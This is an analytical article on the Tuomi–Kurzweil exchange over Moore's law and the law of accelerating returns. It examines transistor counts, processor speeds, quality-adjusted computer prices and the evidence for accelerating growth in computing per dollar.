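# Ilkka Tuomi and Ray Kurzweil on Moore's law and accelerating returns

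## The exchange of 2002 and 2003 and the claims in dispute

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Moore, an American chip engineer who co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The law of accelerating returns, proposed by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the much broader claim that information technologies improve exponentially, that the rate of improvement itself rises, and that the pattern continues from each technology to its successor. Kurzweil uses it to forecast when machines will have the computing capacity of a human brain. In 2002 and 2003 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed first the popular versions of Moore's law and then Kurzweil's law, and Kurzweil answered at length.

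Tuomi worked at Nokia Research Center from 1987 to 2001, later as a principal scientist, and spent 1999 to 2001 as a visiting scholar at Berkeley studying how innovation networks form. In 2002, according to Inforte's biographical page *Tuomi, Ilkka*, he joined the European Commission's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville. Kurzweil was better known. The editor's note to Kurzweil (2003), *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change*, credits him with the first reading machine for the blind and with speech recognition technology. It also gives the central forecast of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that computers would outpace the brain in raw computing power by 2020.

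*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave the fullest statement of that forecast before the debate. Kurzweil estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since a machine also needs the right software. He proposed to develop the software by scanning the brain and copying its design, and he expected the scanners to improve exponentially too. The forecast therefore relies on the law of accelerating returns for both hardware and software, and slower growth than Kurzweil assumed would delay both.

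### The papers and the Stanford debate

Tuomi's first paper, "The Lives and Death of Moore's Law", appeared in November 2002 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. Tuomi argued that it was pointless to ask when Moore's law would end, because it had never accurately described the industry. He extended the criticism to Kurzweil by name in a second paper, "Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change", which Kurzweil quotes in his rebuttal.

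The two men debated at the Accelerating Change Conference, held at Stanford University from 12 to 14 September 2003. *Technological Acceleration* (Nanotechnology Now, 2003), a reprint of the organisers' press release, describes Kurzweil presenting the law of accelerating returns and then facing two critics in turn. Michael Denton, a biologist, doubted that technology could ever model certain properties of living proteins. Tuomi would contend that bad data and cultural overstatement had inflated Moore's law, and that the future of semiconductors depended on the uses people found for them. The conference notice, *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003), listed "Evaluating Kurzweil's 'Law of Accelerating Returns'" among the topics. The singularity in its title is the point at which technical change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. Kurzweil took part from Boston,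 over a link whose three-dimensional projection failed.

Kurzweil's rebuttal, "Exponential Growth an Illusion?", has two dates on its web page, 13 and 23 September 2003. Tuomi replied in "Response to Kurzweil".

### What Moore said, and what others added

Moore's 1965 article was about the cost of manufacturing. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it held, so adding components made each one cheaper. Past a certain point, though, complex chips failed so often in production that the waste cancelled the saving. The cost per component was therefore lowest at a certain number of components, which Moore put at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965, and expected to reach 1,000 within five years. He treated existing chips as examples of this cheapest type and found that their component counts had roughly doubled every year since 1959. At that pace, a chip would hold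 65,000 components by 1975.

In 1975 Moore returned to the prediction and broke the growth since 1959 into causes. Chip area had grown about 20 times, and smaller parts had raised the density about 32 times, for a combined 640-fold increase. Moore attributed a further factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts and better isolation between components. That source was running out, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

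Tuomi has two complaints about this revision. The first is that the calculation treats Moore's example for 1975, a memory device with 16,384 bits, as a chip with 64,000 components. The second is that Moore changed what he was measuring without saying so. The 1965 article tracked the chip with the lowest cost per component, whereas the 1975 talk tracked the most complex chip that anyone could make. By 1979 Moore was labelling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted against it fell one to three orders of magnitude below it. The second complaint seems more serious, because the complexity of the most complex chip can keep rising on schedule while that of the chips people buy follows a different path.

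Moore explained in a 2000 interview that the 18-month figure came from a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year rule with the rise in clock frequency, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," he said. Intel's website nonetheless attributed the figure to Moore in April 2002. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast, defined Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time but based its near-term microprocessor forecasts on a three-year doubling time.

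As the number spread, so did the list of things that were supposed to double. Tuomi identifies three extensions:

- The processing power of a chip doubles every 18 months. Tuomi cites Bill Gates for this one. It replaces a count of parts with a measure of work done per second, and so needs some theory of how extra parts turn into extra work.
- Computing power doubles every 18 months, as Al Gore put it. A computer also has memory, disks, connections between them and software, and this version needs all of these to keep up with the processor.
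- The price of computing power halves every 18 months, a version that Tuomi takes from the economist Robert Gordon. Here buyers and sellers enter, and the market has to pass on the technical gain at the same pace.

Tuomi grants that any of these claims might still be true, even though Moore made none of them. The misquotation is a historical matter, but testing the claims requires chip specifications and computer prices.

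The two sides hardly differ on the 18-month figure. Kurzweil concedes in the rebuttal that it is wrong for most measures, and the 2001 essay had already given Moore's interval as 24 months. But Kurzweil added in that essay that electrons in a smaller circuit have less distance to travel, so the circuit also runs twice as fast. Twice the transistors at twice the speed gives four times the computing power in 24 months, or a doubling every year. Kurzweil was therefore defending a faster rate for computing power than the popular 18-month doubling, which Tuomi thought was already too fast.

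### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treats technology as an evolutionary process, continuous with biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers make it faster to develop even better ones. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil holds that this makes the growth rate itself increase.

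The essay puts both feedbacks into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. Knowledge and computing power then grow at the same constant percentage rate. Kurzweil next multiplies V in the second line by N, the total spending on computation, which he assumes grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate of W becomes C1 × C2 × N, which rises as long as spending rises.

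Kurzweil's algebra contains an error here. His printed solution multiplies out to an exponent in t², so the growth rate rises only linearly. The error does little harm, because the equations do yield the accelerating curve he wanted. The model's assumptions matter more. If spending levels off, the same equations give ordinary exponential growth, with no acceleration in the growth rate. Even that exponential growth depends on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which the equations do not establish.

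Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off as the method nears its limits. He argues that exponential growth continues in the long run because a new method takes over when the old one runs out. He counts five methods of computing so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and the integrated circuits to which Moore's law applies. In the essay, he expected Moore's law to expire by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it. To compare all these methods, Kurzweil measures calculations per second per dollar, since a relay machine has no transistors to count but its speed and price can be compared with a modern computer's.

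Kurzweil's forecast requires the cost of computing to keep falling at the same rate after chipmakers can no longer shrink their circuits. The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil named several technologies that might take over but gave no reason why any of them should keep to that rate. Economists distrust forecasts that merely extend a past trend through a structural change. Kurzweil would have to answer that computing has already come through four such changes. That is some evidence, though four cases are few to base a law on.

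### Constant growth and rising growth

Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage in each period. If a quantity starts at N0 and has a doubling time T, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Small differences in T produce large differences in growth over time. A million-fold gain takes about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576), or about 20 years when T is one year, 40 years when it is two and 60 years when it is three. Tuomi calculates that over the four decades that writers often claim for Moore's law, growth with a one-year doubling time exceeds growth with a three-year doubling time by eight orders of magnitude, so it would take 100 million chips on the slower path to match one on the faster path.

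The same arithmetic applies to the forecast about the brain. Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century implies that $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. Reaching 2 × 10^16 from that level takes 23 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Years to a million-fold gain | Year in which $1,000 buys one brain's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 20 | 2023 |
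| 18 months | about 100-fold | 30 | 2034 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 40 | 2046 |
| 3 years | about 10-fold | 60 | 2069 |

This is why the dispute over the wording of Moore's law mattered for artificial intelligence. In *The Pessimist*, a short comment on Tuomi's paper, Kling inferred from the data a doubling time of perhaps three years and called the difference very significant for long-term predictions such as Kurzweil's.

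Kurzweil does not in fact assume a constant doubling time. In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. By the 2001 account, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the century's machines, for calculations per second per $1,000 in year y, is

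C(y) = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth is double exponential because the year appears in an exponent inside an exponent. The implied doubling time is about four years in 1900, a little over two in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. If the trend continues, it falls to about eight months by 2049.

If the doubling time had stayed at its value for 2000, the forecast date for one brain's capacity would be only about four years later, in 2028, but the date for ten billion brains would be about eighteen years later, in 2068. The nearer date therefore depends far more on whether the doubling time around 2000 was really close to one year than on whether it was still getting shorter.

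The dispute involves three separate questions: whether chips and computers improved by rapid multiplication at all, whether the rate was constant, and whether it was rising. A quantity that doubles in two years, takes four years to double again, and then three more to double a third time has grown eightfold in nine years. Its growth is rapid and multiplicative, but the rate is neither constant nor steadily rising.

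Much of Tuomi's first paper tests whether the rate was constant by comparing the records with a fixed 18-month or two-year schedule, and it reports large and irregular departures. These departures refute the popular versions of Moore's law, but they are weaker evidence against Kurzweil's position, because he also denies that the rate was constant. To refute the law of accelerating returns, Tuomi would have to show that the doubling time for computing per dollar did not shrink over the long run. A slowdown in transistor counts alone would not be enough, since Kurzweil could reply that engineers had found their gains elsewhere. Kurzweil, in turn, has to show that the doubling time did shrink. A steep curve on a chart establishes only rapid growth, which Tuomi never denied, and the *First Monday* paper says that technology had "without doubt" advanced rapidly.

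## Transistor counts and processor speed

Tuomi began by testing Moore's law against the number of transistors on a chip, the measure closest to Moore's own. Intel's website listed 2,250 transistors for its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of 2000. If the count had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had nearly 1.5 billion transistors. Doubling every two years would have given it about 52 million.

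Because transistor counts grow exponentially, even a short delay produces a large shortfall, so these misses are easier to judge in time. The Pentium 4 was about five doublings short of the 18-month schedule, or nearly eight years late. After 29 years, it was only seven or eight months behind the two-year schedule. The first and last counts alone imply a doubling time of between 24 and 25 months. Tuomi's figures therefore rule out the 18-month version but closely match Moore's 1975 figure of two years.

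Growth between the end points was less regular. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors. Doubling every two years would have given it about 18 million, so it was more than two and a half years behind. Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III and Celeron, and fitted separate trends to successive periods. The transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

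Some of the irregularity in transistor counts comes from cache memory, a small fast store for data in current use. Starting with the 486 series, Intel put cache on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Memory packs transistors more densely than logic does, so the count jumps whenever designers move memory onto the chip. The 300 MHz Celeron of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the 300A version that followed a couple of months later had 19 million, with all the extra transistors in memory. The Pentium II looks late partly because its larger cache sat on separate chips in the same package. Tuomi also says that most of the Pentium 4's transistors were cache, but that share seems too high, because its main cache held 256 kilobytes, which at the usual six transistors per bit comes to less than 13 million of the 42 million.

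The date assigned to a chip is also open to choice. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when buyers could first get it, or perhaps to 1983, based on the volume shipped. On a two-year schedule, those seven years amount to three and a half doublings, or an 11-fold difference in the expected count. As Tuomi points out, most charts of Moore's law do not explain how they date their chips, and anyone free to choose the dates can easily get a straight line.

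### Leading chips and all chips

In his rebuttal, Kurzweil fitted a line to only Intel's leading processors and found a doubling time of two years with an R² of 0.9873. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Kurzweil objected that Tuomi had mixed in the cheaper variants that Intel sold alongside its best chips, and that trends fitted within chip families miss the jumps between families.

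Suppose, for example, that a company launches a new processor family every four years with four times as many transistors as the last, and releases a final variant with 25 percent more transistors three years after each launch.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First family, launch | 0 | 1 |
| First family, final variant | 3 | 1.25 |
| Second family, launch | 4 | 4 |
| Second family, final variant | 7 | 5 |
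| Third family, launch | 8 | 16 |
| Third family, final variant | 11 | 20 |

The transistor count doubles every two years from one family's launch to the next, but within any one family it would take more than nine years to double. A trend fitted to the four chips in the first two families gives a doubling time of about 33 months, even though no launch was late. Adding the third family shortens it to 28 months because the calculation then includes another jump between families. Tuomi's own 33-month trend, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence, covers two families, the 80386 and the 80486. His 54-month trend stops before the jump to the Pentium 4.

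Kurzweil's objection is sound as far as the leading edge goes, but it does not explain everything, because the Pentium II was a leading chip and was still years behind schedule.

Kurzweil's R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The counts span more than four orders of magnitude, and almost any sustained rise over such a range lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a count doubled every 19 months for fifteen years and every 30 months for the next fifteen, a single line fitted to the logarithms would have a doubling time of about 23 months and an R² of about 0.988. That is marginally better than Kurzweil's, although growth slowed by more than a third halfway through. Finding such a change requires checking whether the points bend away from the line, which R² does not measure. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore remarked that his law had come to mean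 almost anything in the industry that looks straight on semi-logarithmic paper.

Kurzweil's fit gives transistor counts a constant doubling time of two years, as Moore forecast in 1975, but his own law of accelerating returns requires the doubling time to shrink. If the fit is right, the acceleration must come from something other than transistor counts.

### Moore's revision of 1975

Tuomi interpreted Moore's change from a one-year to a two-year doubling time as a slowdown, while Kurzweil thought Moore had misjudged the rate in 1965 and later corrected his estimate.

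Moore's 1975 paper, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, supports Tuomi. Moore opens by saying that complexity had roughly doubled every year since the first integrated circuits, and that the slope was likely to change "in the next few years". He expected chip area to keep growing and line widths to keep shrinking as before, with only the gain from clever design running out. The most complex chip he plotted was a charge-coupled device, a memory that passes packets of electric charge along a row of electrodes and needs no contacts inside the array. Designers could hardly pack parts more tightly than that, and Moore allowed them at most another factor of four. The 640-fold growth from larger area and finer lines alone works out to a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he proposed.

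Tuomi reports that in 1979 Moore still described complexity as doubling every year for the first fifteen years and every two years after that, but now explained the slowdown by the difficulty of designing products that could use so many components. In a talk at Caltech that January, Moore (1979) said that beyond memory "I haven't the slightest idea" how to take advantage of very large-scale integration. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also describes him as slowing the future rate, but links this to a growing share of microprocessors, which are less dense than memories. The 1975 paper does not give this reason. According to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Intel's chief executive cited the 1975 revision as a precedent when progress slowed again decades later.

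The best evidence on Kurzweil's side is the 16,384-bit memory device that Moore counted as roughly 64,000 components. Moore did not separately measure his factor of about 100 for clever design. He took the 65,000-fold increase that annual doubling "should" have produced and divided it by 640, so the factor is whatever value made the law hold. Tuomi noticed that Moore's chart places the chip nearer 32,000 components, which would halve the factor. Four parts per bit would give 65,536, but Moore describes no such count. The chip was also unrepresentative of the industry, since Intel sold it for only a few months and did not introduce a 64-kilobit device until 1979.

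Growth may already have been falling below the one-year doubling rate when Moore revised it, but a two-year rate had never held either. Doubling every two years from one transistor in 1959 gives 256 components by 1975. Intel's 8080, a mid-1970s processor much simpler than the memory chips, already had 4,500 transistors. Growth was faster than a two-year doubling before 1975 and slower than a one-year doubling afterwards, so Kurzweil's reading is at best incomplete.

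### Instructions and clock cycles

Kurzweil could still look for the missing acceleration in processor speed. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that circuits double in speed each time their number of transistors doubles.

Tuomi examined Intel's ratings in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) from 1971 to 1995. They rose about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling every three years or a little more, and the best fit for the next ten years gives about the same rate. However, they did not rise for three and a half years after the 80286 of 1982. Tuomi concluded that the ratings had not increased exponentially, and Kurzweil replied that the same chart shows exponential growth. Kurzweil is right about the general shape, because tenfold growth in each of two successive decades is exponential, though with a lot of scatter. But the popular version of Moore's law requires about hundredfold growth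 per decade, so Tuomi is right that the ratings do not support it.

Tuomi's slow rate is again partly an effect of chip variants. Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten versions, some designed to save power or money. Intel rated the 4004 at about 0.06 MIPS and the fastest Pentium of June 1995 at about 219 MIPS, so its leading chips doubled in speed every two years on average.

Clock speed followed a different course. Tuomi used data that the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues had collected on desktop computers sold in the United States. Average clock speed rose about fourfold in the first decade of these machines and somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995. From about 1994 it climbed much faster. The doubling time therefore fell from about five years to about three, and then further, as Kurzweil's law requires. Tuomi suggested that customer demand caused the acceleration, first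 because new operating systems and office programs needed faster processors, and then because consumers took an interest in sound and video.

Moore said his colleague had reached the 18-month figure by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. The arithmetic supports this account, even with the slow clocks of the 1980s. A two-year doubling gives 32-fold growth in a decade, and a fourfold rise in clock speed turns that into 128-fold, or a doubling every 17 months. Tuomi was also wrong to think it "clear" that clocks had risen too slowly to produce the 18-month figure. The arithmetic does not establish, however, that a chip with twice the transistors, running at twice the speed, does four times the work.

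### Computing power and the task

Tuomi's stronger objection is that no measure of computing power is independent of the task. The Intel 8088 took 12 clock cycles on average to execute one instruction, and by 2002 processors could execute three or more in a single cycle. Clock speed does not measure this gain, which is at least 36-fold. Counting instructions is also unreliable, because one instruction may handle a single bit or a thousand. Later processors also worked on several instructions at once. How well they did so depended on the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code, so an engineer could no longer determine a processor's power from its specifications.

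Standard test programs were meant to solve this. A group of workstation makers set up the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation in 1988, and it published its first suite of tests the next year. By 1992 it had to revise them, partly because manufacturers had written compilers tuned to the tests, and some tests had come to measure mainly the skill of the compiler programmers. It deliberately made the new tests incompatible with the old ones, so the two sets of scores cannot be combined into one long series. Even a fast processor could spend its time waiting, because its links to outside memory were about ten times slower than the connections inside the chip.

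Software also absorbed part of the gain. Moore told an interviewer in 1997 that many things took longer on his 196 MHz Pentium with Windows 95 than they had on a 60 MHz 486 with Windows 3.1. Such slowdowns affected what office workers got from their new machines, but they matter much less for Kurzweil's forecast, because a brain simulation doesn't have to run under a desktop operating system like Windows 95.

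Tuomi concluded that there was no well-defined criterion for claiming that computer power had grown exponentially. That goes too far, because one can run the same program on machines from successive years and record the times. A different program will give a different rate, perhaps a very different one, but each rate is a real measurement. The objection does count against any single curve for "computing power" that combines machines built for different work, such as Kurzweil's century-long chart.

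The two men also disagreed about analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Kurzweil is right that their usable precision is finite, even though a voltage can in principle take any value. If noise limits a reading to one part in a thousand, the voltage carries about ten bits, and a digital machine can match that. An analog circuit may still do a particular job with far fewer parts than a digital one, so the comparison again depends on the task.

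### After the clocks stalled

In the rebuttal, Kurzweil reproduced the ITRS clock-speed projections, which rose from under 2 GHz in 2001 to nearly 29 GHz in 2016. The industry kept up for a few years. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, a month after the company cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. In 2016, Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 4 GHz, about a seventh of the projected speed.

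Heat limited further increases in clock speed. Engineers had previously lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so a given area of silicon used about the same power even as the clock sped up. This relation, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, according to doc.surf. Smaller transistors leaked current, voltages could not fall much further, and a faster clock would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers instead used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

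Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Graphics and neural networks divide well, but many ordinary programs do not, so Tuomi's point that the rate of progress depends on the task applied even more after 2005. The stall in clock speed also removed one of the two factors in Kurzweil's argument for annual doubling. The clock speed forecast he relied on was badly wrong, though the stall did not refute his law, which concerns calculations per dollar.

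Growth in transistor counts slowed far less. Apple says its 2025 M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, which means the count has doubled every 25 months since the Pentium 4. The M3 Ultra joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and counting only one of them gives a doubling time of 27 months. Apple's basic M4 of 2024, a chip for ordinary laptops and tablets, has 28 billion transistors, which gives a doubling time of 31 months.

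## The price of computing

Kurzweil's law is about how much computing a fixed sum buys, so prices are more directly relevant to it than transistor counts. List prices alone are little help because they don't account for what a machine can do. The median desktop computer sold in the United States roughly doubled in price between 1976 and 1990. By 1999 it cost about the same as in 1978, although it could do vastly more. Economists therefore use quality-adjusted prices, and Tuomi describes two ways to calculate them.

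A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product over time. If a particular PC sells for $2,000 one year and $1,500 the next, its price has fallen by 25 percent, and there is no change in quality to correct for. But a new model has no price for the year before, so the comparison excludes the newest machines.

A hedonic index compares different machines on sale at the same time and estimates statistically what buyers pay for each feature. Tuomi's example is two similar PCs, one with a 60 MHz Pentium and the other with a 100 MHz Pentium. If the faster one costs $500 more than the slower one today, and the same as the slower one cost a year ago, the year's technical progress has been worth about $500 to the buyer.

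The choice of method can greatly affect the measured fall in prices. Cole and colleagues, whom Tuomi cites, found that the price of computer processors fell by 19.2 percent a year between 1972 and 1984 using a hedonic index, but by only 8.5 percent using matched models. The price halves in a little over three years at the first rate and in nearly eight at the second.

### The halving-time error

Tuomi tested the claim that the price of computing power halves every 18 months by converting annual price falls from published studies into halving times. He used estimates by Berndt and colleagues for desktop computers, a rival estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes for personal computers in the late 1990s, and price indexes by Bruce Grimm for chips.

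Kurzweil noticed that the conversion was wrong. If a price falls by a fraction r each year, it is multiplied by 1 − r, and the number of years it takes to halve is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

Tuomi's figures instead match ln 2 / ln(1 + r), the time a price takes to double if it rises by r a year. The two formulas nearly agree when r is small, but computer prices fall too fast for that. A price that falls by 50 percent a year halves in 12 months, but Tuomi's formula gives more than 20. For a fall of 32 percent a year, the correct halving time is about 22 months, and his formula gives 30.

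| Series | Period | Annual fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt, desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt, desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt, desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, personal computers | 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |
| Grimm, memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | none given | 16 months |
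| Grimm, memory chips | 1980–1985 | 37% | none given | 18 months |
| Grimm, memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | none given | 39 months |
| Grimm, microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | none given | 19 months |

Some economists quote logarithmic rates, for which the halving time is ln 2 / r. Tuomi calls his figures average annual growth rates and never describes them as logarithmic. Even if they were, Berndt's 41 percent would mean a halving time of 20 months, still shorter than the 24 months Tuomi gave.

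A price that halves every 18 months falls 37 percent a year. By the corrected figures, desktop prices fell faster than that in the late 1990s and nearly as fast in the early 1990s, and memory prices fell at that rate from 1974 to 1985. Tuomi's flat denial that the cost of computing halved every 18 months is therefore wrong for some periods. The correction also weakens the case for the three-year doubling time that Kling took from Tuomi's paper.

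Tuomi also asked whether anyone around 1990 could have got the 18-month figure from the price studies then available, and concluded that they could not. Most of those studies put the annual fall in price at 20 to 30 percent, which he converted to halving times of 45 and 32 months. The correct values are 37 and 23 months, but both are still longer than 18 months, so his conclusion holds.

Tuomi's finding that the rate varied also holds up. Grimm's microprocessor index fell by 12 percent in 1988 and by 66 percent in 1995. But the variation in desktop prices is awkward for Tuomi's argument against Kurzweil, because their halving time shrank from 42 months to 20 and then to 16, much as the law of accelerating returns requires. The halving time for memory chips lengthened instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014)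 quotes a textbook on a later slowdown in the growth of these chips' capacity. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of memory chips every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 doubling took two years, and capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

The gap between Berndt's and Pakes's estimates is larger than any the arithmetic error produced. For nearly the same machines in nearly the same years, Berndt's estimate implies that prices halved every 16 months, and Pakes's implies every 45 months. Over five years, the price would fall about 14-fold at Berndt's rate but only about 2.5-fold at Pakes's. Tuomi concluded that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted computer prices, which seems fair for personal computers in the 1990s.

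### What buyers pay and what machines do

Kurzweil objected to the hedonic method itself as a measure of progress in computing. A hedonic index values extra speed at what buyers will pay for it, and a machine that is twice as fast rarely costs twice as much. If Tuomi's 60 MHz computer cost $2,000 and the 100 MHz one $2,500, the buyer would get 67 percent more speed, but the index would record only a 25 percent improvement. That may be right for measuring how much better off buyers are, but it is wrong for Kurzweil's forecast, because a brain simulation needs a certain number of calculations regardless of what buyers would pay for them.

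Tuomi also distrusted hedonic indexes because they treat technical advances as gains to the buyer, even where more demanding software has used them up. Following Pakes, he added that the method misses goods that expand what people can do, such as a computer that can connect to the internet for the first time.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of performing standard computing tasks on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern PCs, rather than using hedonic indexes. The cost fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so the cost halved about every 22 months in the first period and about every 13 months in the second. Between 1969 and 2004, official American price indexes for computers fell by 23 to 31 percent a year, while Nordhaus's measure fell by 50 to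 58 percent.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the difference. The first is that official indexes track the prices of components and do not directly measure performance. The second is that computers do much more than compute. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the drives, ports and software that made up the rest were not getting cheaper nearly as fast. Nordhaus thinks the second reason matters more, but his own illustration suggests otherwise. If computation's share of the price fell from 100 to 25 percent over four decades, leaving out the extras would raise the annual decline only from 45 to 48 percent. Most of the gap must come from something else, and the missing measure of performance is the obvious candidate.

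Nordhaus warns readers about logarithmic growth rates, but he mixes them with ordinary ones when he compares supercomputers with smaller machines. He reports that the fastest supercomputer improved by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, and calls this faster than the smaller machines. Its speed rose from 59.7 to 280,600 gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations per second), which is 63 percent a year in logarithmic terms, about the same as his figures for computing per dollar on smaller machines.

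Nordhaus's index links different tests from different periods, so errors could build up. As a check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this direct test the Dell was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 on the linked index. The two figures are close, but the test covered only simple arithmetic. On a set of ordinary PC programs, performance per dollar grew by 52 percent a year between 1992 and 2002, while his index grew by 62 percent. The choice of task therefore mattered, but the doubling times, 16 and 13 months, are both shorter than 18 months.

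### Kurzweil's price calculations

In the rebuttal, Kurzweil calculated his own rates. He compared an IBM 7094, a mainframe in use in 1967, with a 2003 notebook computer. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled about every 19 months, or nearly 23 times in 36 years, for a gain of roughly seven million times. He also put the price of a single transistor at about a dollar in 1968 and about a ten-millionth of a dollar in 2002, which is 23 halvings in 34 years, or one every 17 or 18 months.

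Neither result is near the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil claimed for computing at the end of the century. He came close by combining transistor price with clock speed. The price per transistor cycle, the cost of running one transistor for one clock tick, halved in just over 12 months.

This measure assumes that every transistor does useful work on every clock cycle. A chip with 100 million transistors running at 1 MHz would then count the same as one with a million transistors at 100 MHz. In real chips, most of the transistors in a cache only store data. But the measure gives a reasonable answer for the 1980s and 1990s, when the cost of Nordhaus's standard tasks halved about every 13 months. The agreement may be partly luck, because his figures also include better processor designs and cheaper machines around the chip. Once clock speeds stalled, the price per transistor cycle could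 fall only as fast as the price of the transistor.

### The century-long chart

Kurzweil's main evidence for a rising growth rate is his chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, whereas exponential growth at a constant rate would give a straight line.

Tuomi challenged individual points, including the price of the IBM 7090, an early transistor mainframe, and the date of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Kurzweil defended the overall trend. His argument is stronger for the IBM 7090, because a price error of a factor of two would move only one point by that amount, while the fitted curve rises by more than 14 powers of ten over the century.

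Babbage designed his engine in the 1830s, but the chart places it around 1900. Moving it to the 1830s would flatten the early part of the curve and so make the later acceleration look greater, which would help Kurzweil's argument. But as Nordhaus notes, nobody built the engine in Babbage's lifetime, so it had no price and shouldn't be on the chart.

The early machines are a bigger problem than either of these points. Nordhaus collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for a single machine could differ by a factor of three. He found gains of only about 3 percent a year from manual calculation to the 1940s, or roughly threefold over 40 years, while Kurzweil's formula implies about 6,000-fold growth between 1900 and 1940. Operating costs, which Nordhaus included, may explain part of the disagreement.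 Still, calculators were not far ahead of people even in the 1940s. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120 seconds.

After that, the growth rate in Nordhaus's data changed in steps. It jumped around 1945, slowed in the 1970s to 22 percent a year (a doubling time of more than three years), and jumped again around 1985. The fastest decades were 1945 to 1955 and 1985 to 1995. The average since 1945 is 45 percent a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Kurzweil is right that computing per dollar improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the early part, but in these data the improvement did not speed up smoothly.

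Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of such curves statistically. They used six series on storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured both as performance and as performance per dollar, and five of the six went back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that set a new record, and fitted four kinds of curve:

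- an exponential with a constant doubling time
- two exponentials joined at a break, so that the doubling time changes once
- Kurzweil's double exponential
- a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates so sharply that it reaches infinity at a definite date.

Nagy and colleagues rejected the constant exponential for all six series. They compared the other curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Compared with the hyperbolic curve, the double exponential scored worse on four series and the two-piece exponential scored better on five. They considered the differences too small to say which curve was best.

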